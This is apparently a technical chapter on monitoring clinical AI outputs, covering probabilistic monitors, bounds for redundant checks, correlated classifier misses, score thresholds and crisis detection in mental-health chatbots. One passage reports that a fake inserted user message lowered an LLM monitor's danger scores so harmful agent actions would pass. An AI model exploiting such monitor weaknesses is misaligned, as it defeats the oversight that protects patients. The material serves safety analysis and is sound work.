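If nobody can write down the right condition, one option is to learn part of it. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that estimates the probability of trouble later in a task and intervenes before it happens. The tests used simulated household robots and self-driving cars.

ProbGuard first reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts chosen by experts. For a kitchen robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for longer than ten minutes. ProbGuard then uses recorded runs, called traces, to count how often one combination of facts leads to another. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, so the estimated probability of that step is 31/184, or about 17%. The resulting table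 of probabilities is a Markov chain. The monitor uses it to compute the chance that the robot will never reach a state the experts have marked as unsafe, and intervenes when that chance drops below a threshold.

Without a monitor, the robot behaved unsafely in 40.6% of runs and completed 59.4% of its tasks. When ProbGuard halted the robot whenever the estimated chance of staying safe fell below 0.9, unsafe runs dropped to 2.6%, but completed tasks also dropped, to 10.4%. Sending the robot a warning instead of halting it resulted in 14.1% unsafe runs and 47.7% completed tasks.

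In the driving tests, the monitor warned before the violation in every scenario. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, but one of its warnings came 0.01 seconds before the violation. The earliest warning came almost 39 seconds before the violation, at a threshold of 0.7, but at that threshold the monitor also flagged every safe drive.

Wang and colleagues also give a statistical bound on how far the estimated probability can be from the true one. The bound depends on several assumptions:

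- The next state depends only on the current combination of facts. If a patient mentioned chest pain ten messages ago and the chosen facts do not record it, the monitor will treat the conversation like any other.
- The experts have marked the right states as unsafe, which for an overlooked stroke is the same unsolved problem as before.
- The traces represent future use.
- There are enough traces. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, the driving models needed between 185 and 1,016 traces each. Wang and colleagues used 30, and state that they did not try to certify the models.

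An error of 0.1 would also be far too large for the medication assistant in the earlier example, where only 0.01 of answers are unsafe. The figures of 185 to 1,016 apply to a method that assigns zero probability to any step absent from the traces. A variant that avoids this needed an impractical number of traces for driving. ProbGuard may well be a useful early warning, but so far its bound is not usable as evidence in a safety case for rare clinical harm.

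### When two failure probabilities multiply

Two checks that each fail once in 100 cases may fail together more often than once in 10,000. Littlewood and Rushby worked out a situation in which engineers can legitimately multiply the two failure rates.

The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, for example, has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of faults, so the requirement was that it fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 occasions when the reactor needs to shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and far simpler, so someone might reasonably claim that its design has no faults.

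Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Littlewood and Rushby describe them by different kinds of probability:

- *p* is the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand.
- *q* is the probability that B is not perfect, where "perfect" means that B will never fail on any demand, however long it operates.

The argument then takes four steps:

1. The reactor is in danger only if A and B both fail on the same demand.
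2. A perfect B never fails, so danger requires that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The chance of danger is then at most the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.
4. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about B. It gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand, once *p* is known. The two probabilities therefore multiply, and the chance that both fail is at most *p* × *q*.

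For the medication assistant, a demand might be a draft that exceeds the daily paracetamol ceiling. Suppose a scored classifier misses 1% of such drafts, so *p* = 0.01. Suppose also that engineers and pharmacists, having studied the dose rule, its specification and its proof, put the probability that the rule could ever release such a draft at 1%, so *q* = 0.01. The chance that both checks release such a draft is then at most 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

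The figure of 1 in 10,000 averages over two possibilities. There is a 99% chance that the rule is perfect and no excessive dose will ever get through, and a 1% chance that it has a flaw that lets through up to 1 in 100 excessive doses, week after week. The hospital should therefore not expect to observe a rate of 1 in 10,000. The figure is a reasonable basis for deciding in advance, but a hospital that finds one excessive dose among its released answers has learned that the rule is flawed.

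Proving B's code correct is also not enough for the bound, because Littlewood and Rushby apply "perfection" to the whole design and implementation of a channel. If the dose rule gets its numbers from a language model that sometimes misreads a draft, the channel is certainly imperfect and *q* is 1, however good the proof. If the rule instead reads dose and frequency from separate fields, a small *q* is plausible again.

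Some faults could also defeat both checks at once. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability *C* for these, so the bound becomes *C* + (1 − *C*) × *p* × *q*. They suggest that 1 in 100,000 could be a plausible and cautious value of *C* for a system such as a reactor's. Suppose a hospital puts the probability at 1 in 1,000 that its specification is wrong in a way that also affected the classifier's training, for example because both use a 4,000 mg ceiling for patients who need a lower one. The bound rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0011, and nearly all of it comes from the probability of a shared fault. Halving the classifier's miss rate would barely lower the bound, so another review of the specification would be a better use of time.

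Nobody knows *p* and *q* exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. Someone who sees A fail in testing may wonder whether the developers of both systems understood the requirements. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) presents a method that needs only the assessor's separate beliefs about each number, but it gives a more pessimistic bound.

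### Why a classifier's miss rate cannot take the place of q

If a second scored classifier with a measured miss rate of 5% replaces the dose rule, *q* is 1, not 0.05. This is because *q* is the probability that the check is imperfect, and a classifier that missed 5% of the test cases is definitely imperfect. The bound becomes *p* × 1 = *p*, so the second classifier does not lower it.

The argument goes wrong at step 4. If B has missed this draft, that suggests the draft is a difficult one, so A is more likely to miss it too. Knowing only that B has a flaw somewhere gives no information about this draft.

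A test with no misses is weak evidence that a classifier is perfect, because its miss rate may be too low to show up in the test. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) report from their earlier work that, under the most cautious assumptions, even an endless series of successful tests would not increase confidence in perfection. Evidence for a low *q* has to come mainly from analysis of the design against a specification, and a learned classifier has no such specification.

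Zhao and colleagues offer a weaker requirement, "quasi-perfection", which means a failure probability below a tiny number ε. The bound is then ε × (1 − *q*) + *p* × *q*, where *q* is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect. For a reactor protection system that faces two demands a year for 50 years, they calculate that an ε of about 1 in 10,000 gives a 99% chance of no failure in its lifetime.

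A medication assistant faces far more demands. If it produces 100 unsafe answers a week, or 5,200 a year, ε would have to be about 1 in 500,000 for a 99% chance of a year without a miss. A classifier that misses 5% of unsafe answers would let 260 through in that year, so it is far from quasi-perfect.

A scored classifier can still serve as A alongside a verified rule, as in the paracetamol example. But this works only for hazards that the rule covers completely, and for those the rule already provides most of the protection. There is no rule to serve as B for an overlooked stroke, where a classifier would be most valuable.

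### What shared misses do to a pair of classifiers

Two imperfect classifiers can be better than one. Littlewood and Rushby point out that experiments with independently written programs have found large benefits on average, even though the programs did not fail independently. The benefit for a particular pair has to be measured.

Suppose each of two classifiers misses 5% of unsafe answers, and the system blocks an answer if either one flags it. The table shows how many unsafe answers get past both, assuming 5,200 unsafe answers a year.

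| Share of the first classifier's misses that the second also misses | Unsafe answers that both miss | Number per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 5% (independent) | 0.25% | 13 |
| 20% | 1% | 52 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 130 |
| 100% | 5% | 260 |

If the classifiers are independent, the second one removes 95% of the first one's misses. If they share half of their misses, it removes only 50%, and ten times as many unsafe answers reach users as one would predict by multiplying their miss rates.

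Two classifiers can share half of their misses under ordinary conditions. Suppose that 90 of every 100 unsafe answers are easy, and both classifiers always catch them. The other 10 are hard, and each classifier independently has a 50% chance of catching each one. On average, each classifier misses 5 answers in 100. Both miss a quarter of the hard answers, or 2.5 in 100, which is half of each classifier's misses. Across all 100 answers, the misses are not independent, because they all fall on the same 10 hard answers.

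The general formula, which Littlewood and Rushby take from earlier work by Littlewood and Miller, is

chance that both fail = (failure probability of A × failure probability of B) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the same cases tend to be difficult for both classifiers. In the example it is 0.025 − 0.0025 = 0.0225, nine times the product. The covariance can be negative if each classifier is strong where the other is weak, and designers should aim for this.

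Two clinical classifiers have many reasons to share their misses. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-case templates for autonomous systems, recommend recording such reasons explicitly as "defeaters" and then answering each one. For a claim that two classifiers fail independently, the defeaters would include:

- The developers built both on the same base language model, or trained both on labels from the same clinicians. (AI judges built from similar models can share errors for the same reason.)
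- Both read the same patient record, and an allergy is missing from it.
- Both read the same conversation, which contains misleading text.

Some evidence supports the last one. Zabolotnii cites a research deployment in which a language model scored an agent's actions for danger and stopped any action that scored 3 or more out of 10. In a test, when the researchers inserted a fake message from the user, the average score of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7. In 12 of 30 runs the score fell below 3, so the action would have gone ahead. A second model that read the same message might well have made the same mistake.

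A check complements the classifier better when it uses different information. For example, a rule that compares the drafted drug with the pharmacy's dispensing history does not depend on what anyone wrote in the conversation. Both could still fail together if the pharmacy record were wrong, but that is a much narrower problem.

The direct way to measure the overlap is to run both classifiers on the same unsafe answers and count how many both miss. Among 1,000 unsafe answers, the expected number of joint misses is 2 or 3 if the misses are independent and 25 if half of them overlap, so a test of this size would usually distinguish the two cases.

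The unsafe answers have to be the clinical model's own errors, because the measured miss rates depend on the mix of easy and hard errors. Errors that researchers plant in good answers may be easier to spot than real ones. If only 2 in 100 planted errors were hard, each classifier in the example would appear to miss 1% of errors, and the pair 0.5%, when the true rates in use are 5% and 2.5%.

A better clinical model can also change the mix of easy and hard errors. Suppose an update cuts the easy errors from 90 a week to 10 and leaves the 10 hard ones. Each classifier now misses 25% of unsafe answers instead of 5%, and the pair misses 12.5% instead of 2.5%. The classifiers are no worse, and 2.5 unsafe answers a week still get past both, so patients are no worse protected. But a claim of "no more than 5% missed" in a safety case would now be false, and applying the old 2.5% to the new model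 would give a prediction of 0.5 unsafe answers a week getting past both, instead of 2.5.

The second classifier can also stop more safe answers. If each classifier stops 4% of safe answers, the pair stops between 4% and 8%, depending on how much their false alarms overlap. In the example with 10,000 answers a week, clinicians could have almost 400 more safe answers to review. Littlewood and Rushby include false alarms in their estimate of total risk because a monitor that interrupts at the wrong moment can itself cause harm, as on the A300.

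### Adding up risk scores or requiring every check to pass

A system with several checks needs a rule for combining their results. It can add the results into one risk score and block the output if the total reaches a threshold, or it can block the output if any check fails. CareGuardAI uses the second rule, requiring an answer to pass separate checks for safety and hallucination.

Adding scores from separate checks is dangerous because clean results on some checks can in effect offset a violation on another. Suppose a dose violation adds 0.45 to the total, a drug interaction 0.30 and an allergy 0.25, and the system blocks a draft when the total reaches 0.6. A draft with only an excessive dose scores 0.45 and goes out. So does a draft with both an interaction and an allergy, which scores 0.55.

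These weights and this threshold come from a software vendor's introductory example for filtering messages, which Zabolotnii used as a test case. The study compared the two ways of combining checks, using the same three detectors for both, on changes a coding agent might make to files. Zabolotnii constructed 87 faulty changes, such as writing outside the permitted folder or hiding a password in the code, and 87 harmless ones. Of the faulty changes, 63 called for a block and 24 for human review.

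At the vendor's example settings, the sum let through 56 of the 63 changes it should have blocked and all 24 that needed review. The 7 it stopped had each triggered two detectors. The gates let through none of the 63. At first they let through 7 of the 24 review cases, and this fell to zero only after Zabolotnii improved a detector using those same cases, so the zero is not evidence of how the gates would perform on new ones.

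The sum did much worse in the comparison entirely because of its settings. When Zabolotnii searched for the best weights and threshold in hindsight, 30 of the 114 combinations tried led the sum to the same decision as the gates in every case.

For detectors that give only yes or no, the sum and the gates agree on every case if and only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. Any one detector is then enough to reach the threshold, so each acts as a gate. If the threshold is higher than some detector's weight, a case that triggers only that detector will pass the sum and fail the gates. This assumes that the weights and threshold are positive and that each detector fires alone in some case. In the medication example, lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.25 would make the sum and the gates agree.

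A developer could make a weighted sum of checks safe by choosing the weights and threshold well. But anyone who later added a fourth check with a weight of 0.10 would have to remember to lower the threshold to 0.10, or the new check could not block an output on its own. Gates rule out this mistake because each check can block an output by itself. With gates, the log also shows which check failed, which a reviewer could not tell from a total of 0.45.

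The choice is less clear for classifiers that give graded scores, which the proof does not cover. If a draft scores just below the threshold on three classifiers, the three scores together could be good evidence that something is wrong. Separate gates would release the draft, but a well-designed combined score might not. Gates also accumulate false alarms. Five independent gates that each stop 4% of safe answers would together stop about 18%. A sensible arrangement is to keep verified rules as gates and combine only the learned scores, so that no low score can overrule a rule that has fired. Zabolotnii's contract has much the same division. It uses soft measures for monitoring and routing, and nothing can offset its mandatory checks.

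The choice between a sum and gates matters less than which faults the detectors can pick up. Zabolotnii had a language model from another company write 124 new cases. The model had access to the policy and a general description of the gates, but not to the code or the earlier cases. Of 79 faulty changes, the gates let through 35, and the tuned sum let through the same 35.

Some of those were not real failures of the detectors. Two came from a fault in the test set-up, 11 were placeholder passwords that the detector is designed to ignore, and 6 were of a kind it was never meant to catch. That leaves 16 of 62 (26%, 95% interval 17% to 38%). Half of the 16 switched off software tests in ways the detector did not recognise. All of the cases are artificial and concern code, so the percentage can't be used to estimate a miss rate in medicine, but the reason for the agreement also applies there.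 Two rules that read the same detectors share all the misses that come from those detectors. For the man who keeps dropping things with his right hand, the dose, interaction and allergy checks would all find no problem, and either rule would let the dangerous answer through.

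## How an output classifier turns a score into a decision

A scored classifier might catch a dangerous answer, but it produces only a score. Someone has to set the score at which the system withholds an answer. This threshold determines how many dangerous answers get through and how many harmless ones clinicians have to review.

### Where the number comes from

Developers get scores in several ways, and only some of the results are probabilities.

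One way to get a score is to use a guard model, a language model trained to read a draft and reply "safe" or "unsafe". Before replying, it computes a probability for every word it could write next. Suppose "unsafe" gets 0.03, "safe" gets 0.96, and all other words share 0.01. The developer ignores the other words and takes 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.96), or about 0.03, as the score. This is the probability that the model writes "unsafe" rather than "safe", not the probability that the draft is unsafe. Rewording the model's instructions can change the score even if the draft stays the same.

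A trained classification layer takes as input an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The layer multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results to get a total *z*, and converts *z* to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z). A total of −3.5 gives a score of about 0.03. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit a set of labelled examples, so a score estimates how often similar examples in that set were unsafe. It may not match how often similar outputs are unsafe at a particular hospital.

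Semantic entropy measures disagreement among repeated answers. The developer asks the clinical model the same question ten times, groups the answers by meaning, and computes −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. If all ten answers say to take methotrexate once weekly, the entropy is 0. If seven say weekly and three say daily, it is 0.61. If all ten differ, it is 2.30, so the score is not a probability. Semantic entropy can reveal made-up details, which tend to change from one answer to the next, but a model that wrongly says "once daily" all ten times also scores 0.

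The developer can also ask another language model, called a judge, to rate the draft. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* used such a judge to rate 620,699 ChatGPT conversations 0, 1 or 2 on four scales, including the severity of distress. These ratings rank the conversations, but a 2 does not mean twice the risk of a 1. A judge can also write "3%" if asked for a probability, but that figure may be no more than plausible text.

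Running a judge several times and counting its votes does not produce a probability either. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) ran a judge four times on each of 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot, to look for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. In one batch, clinicians reviewed 68 conversations that Ash's own classifier had not flagged but that had at least three votes out of four. They confirmed a risk in 35 of them, or 51%, although three votes out of four might be read as a 75% probability.

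### The threshold that minimizes cost

If a score is a sound probability, the losses from the two types of error determine the best threshold. Let *p* be the probability that a draft is unsafe, C_false the loss from stopping a safe draft, and C_miss the extra loss from releasing an unsafe draft instead of stopping it. Both losses can be measured in money, minutes or units of harm, provided they use the same unit.

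- Stopping the draft is a mistake only if it is safe, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false.
- Releasing the draft is a mistake only if it is unsafe, so the expected cost is *p* × C_miss.

Stopping is therefore the cheaper choice when *p* × C_miss is greater than (1 − *p*) × C_false, which rearranges to:

*p* > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a needless review, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or a 1% chance that the draft is unsafe. The system should therefore stop a draft that is 98% likely to be safe. On average, 100 such drafts contain two unsafe ones. Releasing those two would be as bad as 198 needless reviews, while stopping all 100 drafts would cause only 98.

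The formula can also be used to work out the relative harm of the two errors that a given threshold implies. A guard model that replies with the more probable of its two words has a threshold of 50%, which is right only if a missed overdose is no worse than a needless review. Probably nobody at the hospital believes that, but a developer who keeps the default setting is acting as if it were true.

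Different harms need different thresholds. If releasing "once daily" for methotrexate is as bad as 9,999 needless reviews, the threshold for that error should be 0.01%. Omitting a reminder to take a tablet with food is perhaps as bad as nine needless reviews, so its threshold should be 10%. A classifier with one score for "unsafe" has to apply the same threshold to both errors.

The best threshold also depends on how good the fallback is. If reviewers approve half of the unsafe drafts they see, stopping a draft prevents only half as much harm, and the best threshold in the 99-to-1 case rises from 1% to about 2%.

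### Misses and reviews in the 10,000-answer example

The assistant in the earlier example drafts 10,000 answers a week, 100 of them unsafe. Its classifier misses 5 of the unsafe answers and stops 396 safe ones. Suppose it makes these errors at a threshold of 1%. The table adds assumed figures for other thresholds and gives each miss a weight of 99 and each needless review a weight of 1.

| Threshold | Answers stopped | Safe answers stopped | Unsafe answers released | Total cost |
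|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 0 | 100 | 9,900 |
| 50% | 70 | 14 | 44 | 4,370 |
| 10% | 190 | 107 | 17 | 1,790 |
| 1% | 491 | 396 | 5 | 891 |
| 0.1% | 1,491 | 1,392 | 1 | 1,491 |
| Stop everything | 10,000 | 9,900 | 0 | 9,900 |

Each step down the table catches fewer additional unsafe answers and takes more work. Lowering the threshold from 10% to 1% catches 12 more unsafe answers and adds 289 needless reviews, or about 24 per catch. Lowering it again to 0.1% catches 4 more and adds 996 needless reviews, or 249 per catch. The second step is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 249 times as bad as a needless review.

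A hospital may not have the staff for the threshold it wants. At three minutes per review, 491 stopped answers take about 25 hours a week and 1,491 take about 75. If the pharmacy has only 10 hours a week for reviews, it can review 200 answers, which requires a threshold of about 10%. By the formula, that threshold implies that a miss is nine times as bad as a needless review. The hospital has then let staffing set this ratio, probably without anyone discussing it.

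### A safety threshold with no published value

TurkishMedLLM is a Turkish-language medical assistant built into a diabetes app. *Design and Evaluation of a Source-Grounded Medical LLM for Clinical Decision Support* (Jamil, Kavak and colleagues, 2026) defines the assistant's final check with a formula. The system releases an answer if its safety score is at least the threshold τ, and otherwise substitutes a revised or more cautious answer. A high score here means safe, so raising τ makes the system stricter.

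The article calls the threshold τ "predefined" but gives neither its value nor a reason for choosing it. It lists what the safety score should take into account, such as support from the retrieved sources and advice to seek urgent care, but gives no formula. The experiments compare five versions of the system, and adding a safety prompt raises the average safety rating from 0.89 to 0.93. None of these comparisons varies τ, so they don't show how many unsafe answers the threshold stops.

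The headline "caution score" of 0.93 is an average over several criteria, including whether the answer avoids unsupported diagnoses and whether it directs patients with high-risk symptoms to urgent care. It does not mean that an answer has a 93% chance of being safe. With five equally weighted criteria, an answer that met four but failed to send a stroke patient to hospital would score 0.80. If the live check used the same average, a threshold τ of 0.75 would release that answer.

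To justify a value for τ, the developers would need answers labelled by clinicians, the number of misses and false alarms at several thresholds, and a stated view of how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. They would also need to settle who reads the answer before the patient does. In one passage of the article, a clinician approves each answer first, while in another the answer goes to the patient's app as well as to the clinician's dashboard. A miss is far more dangerous in the second case, so the threshold should be stricter there.

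### What frequent alerts do to reviewers

The cost formula assumes the reviewer's accuracy is fixed, but a lower threshold gives the reviewer more answers to read, most of them safe. In the example, 81% of stopped answers are safe at a threshold of 1%, and 93% at 0.1%.

If reviewers wrongly approve 10% of the unsafe answers stopped at the 1% threshold, between 14 and 15 unsafe answers reach users each week, as calculated earlier. At the 0.1% threshold, the classifier misses only 1. But if the tripled workload raises the wrong-approval rate to 20%, reviewers wrongly approve about 20 more, bringing the total to nearly 21 and making patients less safe than under the looser setting. The stricter setting breaks even at a wrong-approval rate of about 14%, so even a modest loss of attention would cancel its benefit.

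Clinicians override many of the warnings that hospital software gives them. A high override rate does not by itself prove alert fatigue, because if nine in ten alerts are false, a clinician who judges every alert correctly will override nine in ten. Overrides are dangerous when the alert was correct, and a hospital can count those only by checking what happened to the patients afterwards.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

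The best-known example of a clinical alert threshold is for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which early treatment saves lives. Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis. The model scores patients rather than text, but hospitals must choose a threshold for it just as they would for an output classifier.

In one external test of the first version of the model, a score of 6 or more triggered an alert. Of 38,455 hospitalized patients, 2,552 had sepsis. The model flagged 6,971 patients (18%) but missed 1,709 (67%) of those with sepsis. These figures imply that only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

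Many of the correct alerts added little, because clinicians were already treating the patient. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients it flagged.

Changing the threshold would not have fixed the model, because its AUROC was only 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A lower threshold would have caught more cases of sepsis, but it would also have flagged more patients, and the model already flagged 18% of them.

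Other hospitals got different results from the same product. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A review by Northwell Health researchers, which TechTarget covered, put the average at 0.65. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis was more common. A hospital that adopted another's threshold therefore could not assume it would have the same miss rate.

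Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. The main change, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, was to replace fixed coefficients that were the same at every hospital with a large set of decision trees trained on each hospital's own data.

The second version ranks patients much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. But as with the first version, results varied widely between institutions, most alerts were false, and the alert burden was high. The study recommends that each hospital validate the model locally and silence some alerts. Local training seems to have fixed much of the ranking problem, but better ranking does not remove the many false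 alarms that come with a rare condition.

An evaluation's results also depend on what it counts. The model rescores each patient many times during a stay, and an evaluation can count every score or only the patient's highest score, which gives one result per stay. The same choice arises with chatbots. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, it will flag about 18% of harmless 20-message conversations, and a developer could truthfully advertise either figure.

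### Measured classifiers in clinical chatbots

Many of the clinical text classifiers with published test results screen chatbot conversations for suicide risk or self-harm. They mostly classify what the user writes, so they are not strictly output classifiers, but they turn text into a decision in the same way.

Ash screens messages in two stages. An embeddings-based model flags any message that might indicate risk, and a slower language model then checks the flagged messages to remove false alarms. If the second stage confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources. The second stage cannot recover messages the first one missed, so if the first catches 98% of risky messages and the second confirms 95% of those, the pair catches about 93%.

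Sona, another mental-health chatbot, has no numerical threshold. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026), the language model Claude Opus 4.7 read the whole transcript after each conversation and attached a crisis label if it found evidence of suicidal thoughts or of imminent harm. The wording of the model's instructions serves as the threshold, so a team that wanted fewer misses would have to rewrite the instructions and test them again.

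Artsi and colleagues cite a comparison of GPT-4 with established drug interaction databases on real patients' medication lists. The table lists these tests alongside the most accurate guard from MedGuardBench, the prescription benchmark described earlier.

| System | Who tested it | Test data | Decision rule | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash's risk classifier | Developer's staff and academic co-authors | 20,000 user conversations | Two stages, no threshold published | About 85%, with strong assumptions | Not reported |
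| Sona's crisis label | Company-affiliated researchers | 367 dialogues labelled by clinical experts | Written instructions | 58 of 58 (100%) | 307 of 309 (99.4%) |
| GPT-4 as an interaction checker | Outside researchers | Real medication lists | Written question | About 29% (80 found, against 280) | Not given |
| Best MedGuardBench guard | The benchmark's creators | Patient profiles with prescriptions | Safe or unsafe verdict | 96.0% | 92.8% |

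The rows measure different tasks, so they do not rank the systems.

GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones would probably do better. It missed some serious interactions. The databases flagged 85 combinations that could disturb the heart's rhythm, while GPT-4 flagged 8, or 19 when the researchers asked about that risk specifically. It also gave different answers to identical questions. For interactions already in a database, a deterministic look-up is the obvious choice.

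Sona's specificity could be lower in ordinary use than the 99.4% found in its test, which left out the hardest cases. The comparison group contained only dialogues with neither a confirmed crisis nor any lesser warning sign. This excluded ambiguous conversations, in which someone sounds hopeless but never mentions suicide, and a classifier is most likely to raise a false alarm on these.

Ash's 85% is a rough calculation. The judge flagged 800 conversations, and Ash's classifier had also flagged 456 of them. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. If all 456 shared flags were correct, the classifier caught 456 of 536 cases. But the clinicians did not review those 456, or the roughly 19,200 conversations that the judge did not flag.

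Ash's conversational model made up for most of the classifier's misses. In 77 of the 80 confirmed cases, it offered crisis resources without prompting from the classifier. One user had invented a code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for the level of danger. When the user later wrote only in this code, the classifier did not trigger, but the conversational model recognized the meaning.

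Stamatis and colleagues report the three remaining failures as a rate of 0.38%, or 3 out of 800. That denominator includes 264 conversations in which clinicians found no risk. Without them, the rate is 3 out of 536, or 0.56%. A safety case for layered checks would also need the rate at which the second layer failed when the first had failed, which is 3 out of 80, or 3.8%.

All three failures came from the September batch, when one vote from the judge was enough to send a conversation to the clinicians. In December, a conversation needed three votes out of four, and the clinicians found no failures. Because the rule was stricter, they had only 68 conversations to review, compared with 276 in September, so the December result is weaker evidence than it appears.

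### What happens after the alert

Glasner and colleagues also tracked what happened after an alert. In the phase that included chat monitoring, 172 of 650 participants triggered at least one alert, in conversation or through a questionnaire about suicidal thoughts. Clinicians first tried to contact them after 11.5 minutes on average but reached only 73 (42%). Of the 50 alerts from conversations, 8 came at the weekend, when the clinical team was off duty.

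Assessments found one participant with current suicidal thoughts. The detector had correctly flagged that person at the start of the study, but clinicians could not reach them by phone, email or text message. Clinicians made contact a month later, after the detector correctly flagged the person again, and learned that they had made concrete plans. Assuming that every alert leads to help when choosing a threshold would overstate the system's benefit, and lowering the threshold would not help people the clinicians could not reach.

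### How the Woebot trial built in its guardrails

An earlier trial offers an unusually full description of checks on both sides of a language model. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence*, randomly assigned 160 adults to two versions of Woebot, a mental-health app, for two weeks in late 2023. One version followed fixed rules, and the other, with 81 participants, used a language model. In that version, each message passed through several steps:

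1. A classifier looked for clear intent to harm oneself or others. If it found any, the message did not go to the language model, and the user could open a list of helplines.
2. A second classifier, built on embeddings, redirected off-topic messages, including attempts to override the model's instructions.
3. The prompt told the model not to diagnose, give medical advice or use offensive language.
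4. The cloud supplier's filter checked the prompt and the reply for harmful content.
5. Fixed rules checked the reply's format and searched it for banned words.

Before the trial, testers posed as 42 invented users and saw no violations. Afterwards, two members of the study team reviewed each of the 2,207 generated responses, and all passed.

The result is encouraging for the whole system under lower-risk conditions, but it cannot be used to calculate the sensitivity of any individual check, because the reviewers found no unsafe outputs. The trial also excluded people who had suicidal intent or a suicide plan, or who had attempted suicide in the past year, so the most dangerous conversations were unlikely to occur.

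"Passed" also had a narrow meaning. When one user said only that they felt hungover, the app replied that this "can mean having a good time and creating memories". The reviewers called the reply undesirable but passed it because it stayed on topic and contained no diagnosis, medical advice or offensive language. All of the paper's authors worked for Woebot's maker, and an outside clinician might have set a different standard for passing.

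### Whether chatbots give crisis warnings every time

Outside controlled trials, crisis warnings have been unreliable. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of 11 studies, cites a test in which 48% of commercial chatbot apps never directed a suicidal user to emergency services. Glasner and colleagues cite what appears to be the same test, in which none of the 29 chatbots handled suicidal thoughts acceptably.

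*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports that such tests usually rely on single messages written by researchers. Real users reveal risk more gradually. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) moves closer to real use by simulating whole conversations and comparing an automated safety rating with clinicians' ratings.

A single run also can't show how much a model's answers vary. Stamatis and colleagues asked several models 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. On the six questions that clinicians considered most dangerous to answer, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 almost never answered directly. GPT-5.1 did so 14% of the time on average, and almost all of its direct answers were to one question, which it answered directly in 81 of 100 runs. A tester who asked that question once would have had about a one-in-five chance of not getting a direct answer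 and missing the problem.

The choice of prompts matters just as much. The same GPT models responded appropriately to nearly 100% of a set of plainly unsafe requests, but an AI judge rated between 12% and 44% of their replies to another set of prompts about suicide and self-harm as harmful. Ash's developer ran these comparisons and had an interest in the outcome. Newer models have since replaced the GPT-5 series.

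An output classifier gives the same text the same score, but the clinical model may write a different text each time it answers the same question. If the drafts that answer one patient's question score between 0.8% and 1.3%, a threshold of 1% will stop some of them and release others, so chance will determine whether the patient's answer is released.

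## When a score must be a true probability

A classifier can work even if its scores cannot be read as probabilities. Suppose a hospital blocks every answer that scores 0.01 or more and has measured how many unsafe answers get through. If the developer squared every score and moved the threshold to 0.0001, the classifier would block exactly the same answers, so the hospital's measurement would still hold. Sona's crisis label has no numeric score, and researchers could still measure its sensitivity.

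Calibration, the agreement between scores and observed frequencies, becomes necessary when someone uses the number itself, for example to:

- Set the threshold from harms. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a needless review, the cost formula puts the threshold at a 1% chance of harm. If answers that score 0.01 are really unsafe 5% of the time, the system will release answers it should stop.
- Move the classifier to a hospital with another base rate. A formula can adjust the scores, but only if they were right in the first place.
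- Combine scores by probability. If one classifier gives a 2% chance of a dose error and another a 3% chance of a dangerous interaction, the chance of at least one is between 3% and 5%, provided both numbers are true probabilities.
- Show the score to a clinician. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), a policy brief on radiology, notes that a model's stated certainty strongly influences clinicians. A displayed risk of 2% that is really 10% could persuade a pharmacist to approve an answer too quickly.

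When treatment depends on a fixed risk threshold, a model that overestimates risk can select many more patients than a well-calibrated one. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease and rank patients almost equally well. At the traditional threshold of 20%, the well-calibrated model (AUROC 0.771) would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment. The other model (AUROC 0.776), which overestimates risk, would select 206.

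### Levels of calibration

Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels, each stricter than the one before:

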